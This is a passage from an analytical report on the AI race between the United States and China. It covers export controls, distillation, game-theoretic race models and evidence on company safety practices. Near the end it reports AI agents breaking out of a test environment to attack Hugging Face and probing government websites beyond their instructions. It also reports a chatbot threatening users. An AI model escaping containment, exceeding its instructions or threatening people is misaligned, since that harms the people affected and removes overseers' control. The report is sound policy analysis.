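This weakens the security-dilemma explanation less than it seems to, because the relaxation was never very credible. Washington had blocked and unblocked the H20 within four months, and it tightened the rules on rented chips less than a year after approving the H200. Chinese officials had good reason to expect American supplies to stop again.

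The better objection is that both governments openly seek technological leadership as well as safety, and only one can lead. Mutual alarm makes the competition worse. The release of one Chinese model, for example, prompted a review of every Chinese company's access to foreign data centres. But reassurance alone would not end the competition. Mutual alarm is an even weaker explanation for the conflicts with Russia and Iran, since Washington cut off Russia's chip supply after the invasion of Ukraine and has bombed Iran.

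### Distillation

A developer short of chips can reduce the computing power it needs through distillation. It sends someone else's stronger model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful because they show the weaker model how to reach a solution. Companies also routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

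In September 2026 a joint advisory from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models without permission. It alleges that they did this through millions of requests, beginning in late 2024 at the latest, and that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions and used middlemen known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

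The agencies call distillation a "legitimate and useful" technique, and it is not in itself illegal. They object to its scale and to the breach of the companies' terms of use. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it had not deliberately trained its R1 model on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it used might have contained some.

It is unclear how much distillation has narrowed the gap. According to the advisory, distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and makes training a frontier model much faster and also cheaper.

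Distillation appears to play a smaller role in basic training, judging by the agencies' own numbers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion tokens of American answers would be less than 0.1% of that, so distillation can't have replaced the expensive first stage. The later stage, in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions, uses far less data, so a few billion well-chosen tokens could matter a great deal there. Distillation probably shortens the time a follower needs to reproduce a new skill, but it can't by itself put the follower ahead, because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

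### Pax Silica and chips as a reward

The United States also uses chips to reward friendly countries. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that supply the AI industry with materials and parts, from minerals to finished chips. Israel was among the first to sign its declaration, along with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Australia. Israel contributes chip designers and a large technology industry, and hopes for reliable supplies in return.

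The declaration does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore also signed it, and chips bound for Singapore now need a licence. Israel's position has changed with American policy. The worldwide licensing plan of January 2025 placed Israel in a middle tier, below 18 closer allies, and capped its chip imports. The Trump administration never enforced the plan and formally scrapped most of it in November 2026. Israel's hope of getting 100,000 processors therefore depends on the goodwill of the US president of the day.

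The United States gives favoured partners in the Gulf access to advanced chips in return for security commitments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, almost nine times the number of processors in Israel's national supercomputer. Both had to accept security and reporting conditions, and G42 had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment. Such bargains work as long as China has no comparable chips to offer, and Huawei can't yet meet demand in China.

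### What China, Russia and Iran give one another

Iran supplied Russia with the design of its Shahed attack drone, and Russia now seems to be sending improved versions back. In June 2025 Ukrainian specialists took apart a Shahed that Russia had fired and found a thermal camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots. Together these let the drone recognise a target and steer towards it without satellite navigation. Export controls designed around data-centre chips do little to stop the supply of such cheap, widely sold parts.

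What has reached Iran is less certain. Recorded Future cites press reports that Russia sent parts to improve the drones' communications, navigation and targeting, and offered drones guided by optical fibre, which jamming can't disrupt. Unconfirmed photographs from near Dubai's Jebel Ali port in March 2026 showed wreckage with a Russian factory's markings. Russia also uses AI to plan drone routes around Ukrainian defences and has reportedly given Iran tactical advice. Nobody has confirmed that the AI components or the planning methods were part of the deal.

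The surveillance trade is better established. Iran has had Russian facial recognition and Chinese cameras for years, and Recorded Future links Iran's progress in AI to Russian and Chinese surveillance technology and to Russian drones. But a memory shortage leaves Huawei with few AI chips to export, so neither Russia nor Iran can count on Chinese chips to replace Nvidia's soon.

China's most useful contribution may be the AI models its companies publish for anyone to download. Russia's Yandex built a model on Alibaba's published weights, and Iranian or Israeli engineers can download the same files. That reduces the value of a national model programme, because a state that spends years training its own model must beat a free alternative only months behind the best American models.

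A model whose weights are free to download still needs hardware to run. At one byte per parameter, a model with 700 billion parameters, about the size of Sber's largest, takes up 700 gigabytes. Nine H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can just hold it. A sanctioned government can smuggle in nine chips without much trouble, and they would serve a small team of analysts or hackers. Offering the same model to every ministry, school and company would take thousands of chips, and export controls still matter at that scale.

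## Models of why a race could lower safety

Subsidies and export controls change the gap between rivals, and they may also change how careful the rivals are. That matters to everyone if a powerful AI system could cause a disaster beyond its own country. Such a disaster would hurt the developer too, so competition wouldn't necessarily make developers careless. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models to work out when it would. These models can't prove that any real developer neglects safety, but they can show which conditions would encourage it.

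### A small lead and a bitter rivalry

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that many later ones start from. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is:

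- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the second team overtake. The second team compares two options:

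1. It can stay behind. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, so the second team expects (1 − e)s.
2. It can overtake, by choosing a safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's. It then expects about s − Δ.

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

which is also the formula in the paper. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. At an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4. If the leader tried 0.6 instead, the second team could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4. That would be worth nearly 0.4 to it, compared with 0.3 for staying behind.

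The second team never wins in this version of the model, but the threat that it might is enough to make the leader take fewer safety precautions. In the formula, one unit of capability is the amount a team gives up by being completely safe. If complete safety would set a developer back two years, a lead of six to nine months is a Δ of roughly 0.25 to 0.4. Nobody knows the real delay, so the safety level can't be calculated from the measured gap between countries.

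### When knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They assumed that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that ability matters much more than corner-cutting. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
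| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all its rivals are weak too. When everyone's capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. Knowing rivals' capabilities can therefore raise the danger, as in the first two rows. In the third row, this knowledge lowers the danger because teams with low enmity take fewer risks in a close race.

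More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a weak team is less likely to win.

In 2013 the paper could reasonably compare AI research to the first column, because people knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Public tests of released models have since moved the race towards the third column.

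### Races that luck can decide

The highest score always wins in Armstrong's model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is in performance after any slowdown for safety, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the state in front wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's choice becomes min(1, Δ/e) again, an independent check on Armstrong's formula.

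Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because states gain little from cutting corners when it hardly changes who wins. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high (above about 6 in the paper's main example). At lower levels, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less. Armstrong's warning about information therefore applies best to the final stage of a race towards a well-understood goal, and much less to early research.

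Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues' example shows that a false belief about a rival can speed up a weapons programme. It is weaker evidence about safety, because they don't measure whether American engineers took fewer precautions.

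### Laggards that gamble

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when states deploy a risky technology instead of waiting until they know how to limit the danger. In their model, this depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, so a wide gap is safer. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety for a chance of winning. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the laggard no longer needs to gamble.

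This is nearly the reverse of Armstrong's result, in which a close race is always more dangerous. The results differ because the second team in Armstrong's model can do harm only if it wins the race to build, while a laggard in the later model may deploy a technology it barely understands.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster when states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Suppose that a weapon has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and both states refuse to use it. If researchers cut the chance to 15% and one state decides that this is acceptable and deploys the weapon, the risk rises from zero to 15%. Economists call this risk compensation. Safety research still helps when a state would have deployed the weapon anyway, since the same improvement would then halve the risk.

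### When a safety rule helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when it is worth forcing competitors to be safe. In their model, a team that ignores safety works faster than a careful one but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy whichever behaviour earns the most.

Take a race in which the final prize is near and dwarfs any income along the way. Two careful teams each expect half the prize. Two reckless ones also split it, but they finish v times as fast and keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Caution is therefore better for both if

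p > 1 − 1/v

A reckless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so the temptation is stronger than this comparison suggests. Careful behaviour spreads by itself only if

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

The 3 is the total number of halves of the prize that a reckless team wins against each kind of rival. It wins two halves, or the whole prize, against a careful team and one half against another reckless team.

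If recklessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, fear of a setback keeps teams careful without any rule. Between 33% and 78%, all teams would gain if everyone were careful, but reckless teams get ahead and others copy them, so a rule helps. Below 33%, teams do better by taking the risk, so a rule makes them worse off. Adding teams raises the upper threshold, which widens the range where a rule helps. In a long race where regular income matters more than the distant prize, teams are mostly careful, sometimes more than is good for them.

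These thresholds are based only on the competitors' own gains and losses. Han and colleagues checked that their results for a short race hold when the racers share the setback, but that check does not cover a disaster that harms bystanders. People who get none of the prize would be unlikely to accept a 30% chance of catastrophe just because it was below a threshold of 33%. The result is still useful for showing that a rule does the most good at intermediate risk, where the incentives to be reckless and the reasons for caution are both strong.

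### What a subsidy does to safety

A government that subsidises a developer usually wants a stronger industry, but the subsidy also changes the lead. In Armstrong's model, with an enmity of 1 and an initial lead of 0.2, the effect on whoever ends up in front is easy to calculate:

| Who gains capability | Lead afterwards | Winner's safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Leader gains 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
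| Laggard gains 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both gain 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Laggard gains 0.3 | 0.1, with places swapped | 0.1 |
| Laggard gains 1.2 | 1.0, with places swapped | 1.0 |

A modest subsidy to the laggard makes the race more dangerous, but an enormous one makes it safe, because the laggard takes the lead and no longer has a serious rival. If both governments spend the same amount, the race is as dangerous as before.

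The table assumes that a government can hand over capability directly. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a more realistic subsidy, cheaper compute. Each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. The effect on safety depends on how quickly safety improves with the compute spent on it (α), how quickly performance improves with the compute spent on it (β), and how much harder a more capable system is to make safe (θ). For two identical developers, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β.

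Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, θ is 2, and a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), or about 0.71. If the odds were nine to one, they fall to about 6.4 to one, so the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 90% to 86% even though the developer has doubled its safety spending. With a θ of 0.5, the same doubling would raise the chance to between 91% and 92%. A safety budget is therefore a poor measure of safety unless one also knows how fast the models are improving.

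When one developer turns compute into performance better than the other, the effect of a subsidy on safety depends on who gets it. If safety and performance conflict strongly, subsidizing the stronger developer is safer than subsidizing the weaker one, because it relieves the pressure on the likely winner. If the conflict is severe enough, giving no subsidy is safer still. If safety and performance hardly conflict and either developer could cause a disaster, subsidizing the weaker one is better.

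Jensen and colleagues conclude, as Armstrong's arithmetic implies, that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely. But this assumes the developer wants only to win. A developer that also wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake might spend the subsidy on building it faster. The findings are also less certain than a theorem, because the researchers solved the model numerically for many combinations of values and didn't prove that the pattern always holds.

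Applied to countries, Armstrong's formula suggests that Chinese state funding for AI reduces the safety of the leading American developer, and that American export controls increase it. But controls may also increase enmity. If they raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If they also raise enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.3, which is lower than before the controls. Stafford and colleagues give another reason for caution, which is that a hostile and capable laggard is the most likely to gamble.

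Both calculations treat a country as a single team. If the leader's closest rival is another American company, Chinese subsidies don't change the lead in Armstrong's model until a Chinese developer overtakes that rival. Russian, Israeli and Iranian spending matters even less to safety at the frontier, because none of these countries is close to second place. They could still cause accidents with weaker systems, which the model doesn't cover.

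*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a different kind of help for the laggard, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue the dangerous technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works in a similar way. Jensen and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of the paper, note that the leader has reason to offer such a deal only if the two are not too close in capability. The arrangement would not suit two states a few months apart.

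### Races without a finishing line

Teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety only once. Real developers release one AI system after another and can react to each other, which gives them more ways to cooperate.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate, and both firms risk ruin whenever the more advanced one is above it. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up. In between, either outcome can be stable, and the firms' expectations of each other can decide which occurs. The same should be true of governments, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

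They also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival notices. Armstrong's model, in which information is dangerous, covers a single sprint, where a team that learns its rival is close is tempted to cut corners. In a long competition, information helps because a team can see that its rival is keeping to a slower pace. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that would stop only if their rivals stopped. If they can't observe each other well, they get stuck in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself encourages secrecy, so a race may destroy the conditions for ending it.

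Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how racing affects the risk of catastrophe during the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for all three together, they would take 69 months, with a 4% chance of catastrophe.

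The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between policies is more informative. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, five times the assumed level, but could still choose its own speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. A single laboratory that slowed down would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would slow down only partly. In Gan's baseline, the pressure to race comes mostly from the prize for arriving first, and less from each laboratory ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others.

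### Testing the assumptions

Most of these models assume that one competitor takes a prize the others can't share. That may be true of an AI that could quickly make its owner dominant. It is much less true if the gains come from using AI throughout the economy, as Jeffrey Ding argues they did with earlier technologies, because a country can be the first to benefit from a technology that another country invented first. Armstrong's formula can represent this as low enmity (e). With a lead of 0.2, the leader is completely safe once e falls to 0.2. But if several competitors can each cause a disaster, the loser's carelessness also adds to the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes the race more dangerous, partly because each state bears the whole burden of its precautions but shares the benefit.

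The claim that safety slows a developer down is also an assumption. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an AI arms race in which every state cuts safety to the minimum, but only if aligning AI with human aims holds back its capabilities. Safety doesn't always hold a developer back, since few people would buy a self-driving car that crashed. Jensen and colleagues allow for such cases by letting θ be zero or negative. Developers can profit from preventing failures that customers notice, but they have much less commercial reason to guard against a rare catastrophe that no customer has seen. The assumption is therefore most plausible for the risks that worry these researchers most.

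Racing could reduce safety even if developers skipped no tests. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that when development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with AI at each level of capability. They therefore know less about safety when the next level arrives.

The third assumption is that everyone suffers equally in a disaster. If a failure instead ruined only the developer responsible and let its rival win safely, the second team would have more reason to stay behind. In Armstrong's model, the leader's safety becomes (1 + Δ)/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 1, safety is 0.6, compared with 0.2 when the disaster is shared. A shared disaster is therefore worse both because it harms more people and because it removes a reason for the second team to wait.

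Most of the models also assume that competitors work out their best move, though in Han's they copy whoever is doing well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a similar race with human participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

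The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People in the 60% and 90% groups behaved about equally unsafely, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Their opponents' moves did predict them. In the fullest analysis, of 338 people, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by more than 80%. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The researchers found these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a mistake would ruin everyone.

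### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race is itself dangerous, because it can encourage corner-cutting and make cooperation harder. The models suggest how this could happen, since a leader acts on what it believes about its lead and its rival, whether or not those beliefs are true. If alarming speeches convince it that a lead of 0.2 is only 0.1, it halves its safety. If they convince it that a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, enmity rises and safety also falls.

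How much talk matters depends on the type of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing regardless of what the other does, so changing the language would achieve little. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and races only out of fear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that some recent writers think the race towards superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because it threatens every state with war or loss of control. If so, states would be in something like Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where racing and restraint can each be self-sustaining and talk could influence which one prevails.

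Some critics go further and doubt that the race between countries exists. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the story of a US–China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". On this view, people in the West promote the story, and many of them stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation, while the real race is between companies, most of them based in the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a related charge, that officials and AI companies use national security language as a political weapon against regulation.

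Warnings of an AI race can be true even when they come from people who profit by them, though it is fair to be suspicious of those people. China's latest Five-Year Plan gives AI a prominent place, and the Chinese and US governments both openly seek technological leadership. Critics have a better case against the strongest claim, that Beijing is rushing to build a superintelligence before Washington does, because a plan to put AI into factories, clinics and government offices is not evidence of such a rush.

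If the critics are right, American developers have more room for caution than they think. But a government that mistakenly trusted the critics could be the only one holding back, which is the worst outcome in a trust dilemma. More careful language won't remove that fear by itself, so each side also needs some way to see what the other has built but not yet released.

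## Do AI companies test less and release sooner under competition?

The models predict that a close race will tempt developers to cut corners, but only the conduct of real companies can show whether any have done so. Evidence would include shorter testing, weaker written commitments, missing safety reports, abandoned safeguards and releases timed to a rival's. Rivalry might not be the cause of these changes, however. Testing may take less time because automated tools have improved, and a company without rivals would still want its revenue early. The most useful cases are therefore those where a company names its rivals as the reason, or where rivalry changed while little else did.

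### Rivals in the safety rules

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success, because one aim of its policy was to get other companies to match it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added provisions about competitors to their frameworks.

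OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with Critical capability needs them even during development. OpenAI promised to halt further work on a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

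The April 2025 version added a clause about other developers. If one of them releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has really happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
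- Its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

OpenAI included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". If two companies had the same clause, neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's. But the least careful company in the market would set the minimum for both, and if that company had no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet the condition. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because a second dangerous system adds little risk when anyone can already use the first.

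Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not apply any of the three conditions to this step.

Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared, and also to OpenAI no longer requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said it dropped that requirement because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected rivals to put pressure on its safeguards, but not that OpenAI has lowered any.

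Anthropic has changed more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this amounted to a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with two lists. One covers what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, and the other covers stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but will not commit to following alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem": if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this had not yet happened, so it was acting in anticipation.

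The new policy still obliges Anthropic to delay in two situations involving highly capable models (roughly, those that could take over AI research). If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as the lead lasts. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match them. Neither promise applies in a close race against one careless rival, which is the dangerous situation described in the race models. The first promise resembles Armstrong's formula, in which the leader is only as safe as its lead allows. A revision in April clarified that Anthropic may pause in other cases too.

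Rivalry was one of several reasons Anthropic gave. In its announcement, the company also wrote that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments were putting competitiveness ahead of safety, and that one company might be unable to implement some of the strictest measures alone. It cited a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A monopolist would have had the same problems with tests and hackers, but it could have waited for solutions without losing customers.

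The revision also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outside experts review it. Anthropic has always been able to rewrite its policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

Smaller changes are harder to attribute to competition. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between full assessments of a model, from three months of improvements to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first put its third level of security into effect, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that level had to stop. Each change made it easier to release models on time, but Anthropic gave technical reasons for all three and did not mention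 rivals. For example, it said that testing every three months left too little time for thorough work.

### From six months to less than a week

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI updated its framework, reports appeared that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, as The Decoder notes. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025), in the Financial Times, draws on interviews with eight people familiar with the process. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Some of those testing o3, a much more capable model, had less than a week. The sources blamed competitive pressure from Google, Meta and xAI.

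OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. In its framework, the company also explained that it could now improve its models often and with less training, so it needed tests that could keep up. If each release is a smaller step, it may need less testing. Both explanations are plausible, but they are unlikely to fully explain why testing time fell by more than 95% for a model with new abilities.

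Automation also helps little with some of the most important tests. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, researchers may need to watch people work in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial of this kind and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Faster releases can therefore leave a company knowing too little about the models it is selling, even if it runs every test it planned.

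### What companies publish about safety

Companies have sometimes published safety reports well after releasing the models they describe. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first model card, a short report on tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said the early version was experimental, although the public could already use it. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card and published one in August.

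The safety results that companies do publish are hard to compare. AI News (2026) describes a table in this year's AI Index from Stanford HAI in which most entries for safety and responsibility are blank. Only Claude Opus 4.5 has results for more than two of the benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 has a result for StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks. Nearly all of these developers report scores on tests of ability. Stanford HAI acknowledges that they also test safety internally, so the blanks show poor disclosure but not necessarily poor testing. Still, customers can compare the models on ability but not on safety, which gives developers a stronger incentive to compete on ability.

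Independent safety grades have not fallen as competition has grown. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has experts grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic rose from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind from D+ to C. The institute changed some of its criteria between editions and gives published policies a lot of weight, so part of the rise may reflect better paperwork. The grades also remained low. In July 2025, no company scored above D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as humans.

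AI incidents in a public database rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. That is weak evidence of carelessness, because many more people used AI in 2025 and journalists paid it more attention.

### When ChatGPT arrived

The closest thing to a before-and-after test is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had held back a capable chatbot of its own, partly out of concern for its reputation. Two months after the release, *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (Grant, 2023), in The New York Times, described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and create a "green lane" for faster reviews of whether its products were fair and ethical.

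Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Microsoft presented a new Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot the next day. Within two weeks Microsoft limited the length of conversations because the chatbot had insulted and threatened users during long ones.

This is strong evidence that a rival's release can change how much risk a company accepts, since Google's technology was much the same in January as in October. But rivalry may not explain the whole change, because ChatGPT's popularity also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot, and a monopolist would have wanted to serve them too.

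Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed its first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. OpenAI therefore reached the public first, and Claude followed in March 2023.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work that they could have continued.

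| Date | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some frontier training | Two weeks |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January |

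In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that attack and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have Critical hacking ability. After the attack, the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Its framework required roughly this response. OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework and introduced new monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

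The caution did not delay the product for long. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, at most 24 days after the announcement. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that short of computing power may lose less by pausing training if it can use some of the same chips to serve customers.

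OpenAI paused training again after its agents went beyond their instructions and probed government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates it from 20 September to 1 October.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against a simple race to the bottom, because the company gave up a finished product. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which customers might well have paid for. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to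 meet President Trump, so OpenAI also had a reason to look responsible.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights. Amodei said the delay was not a reaction to a particular incident. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to safety-related projects, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The general alarm still played a part. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had given two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

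### Six weeks that cost three days

Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have used in November.

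A shorter delay could do more if it were repeated. Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. The same forecasting model predicts that if Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

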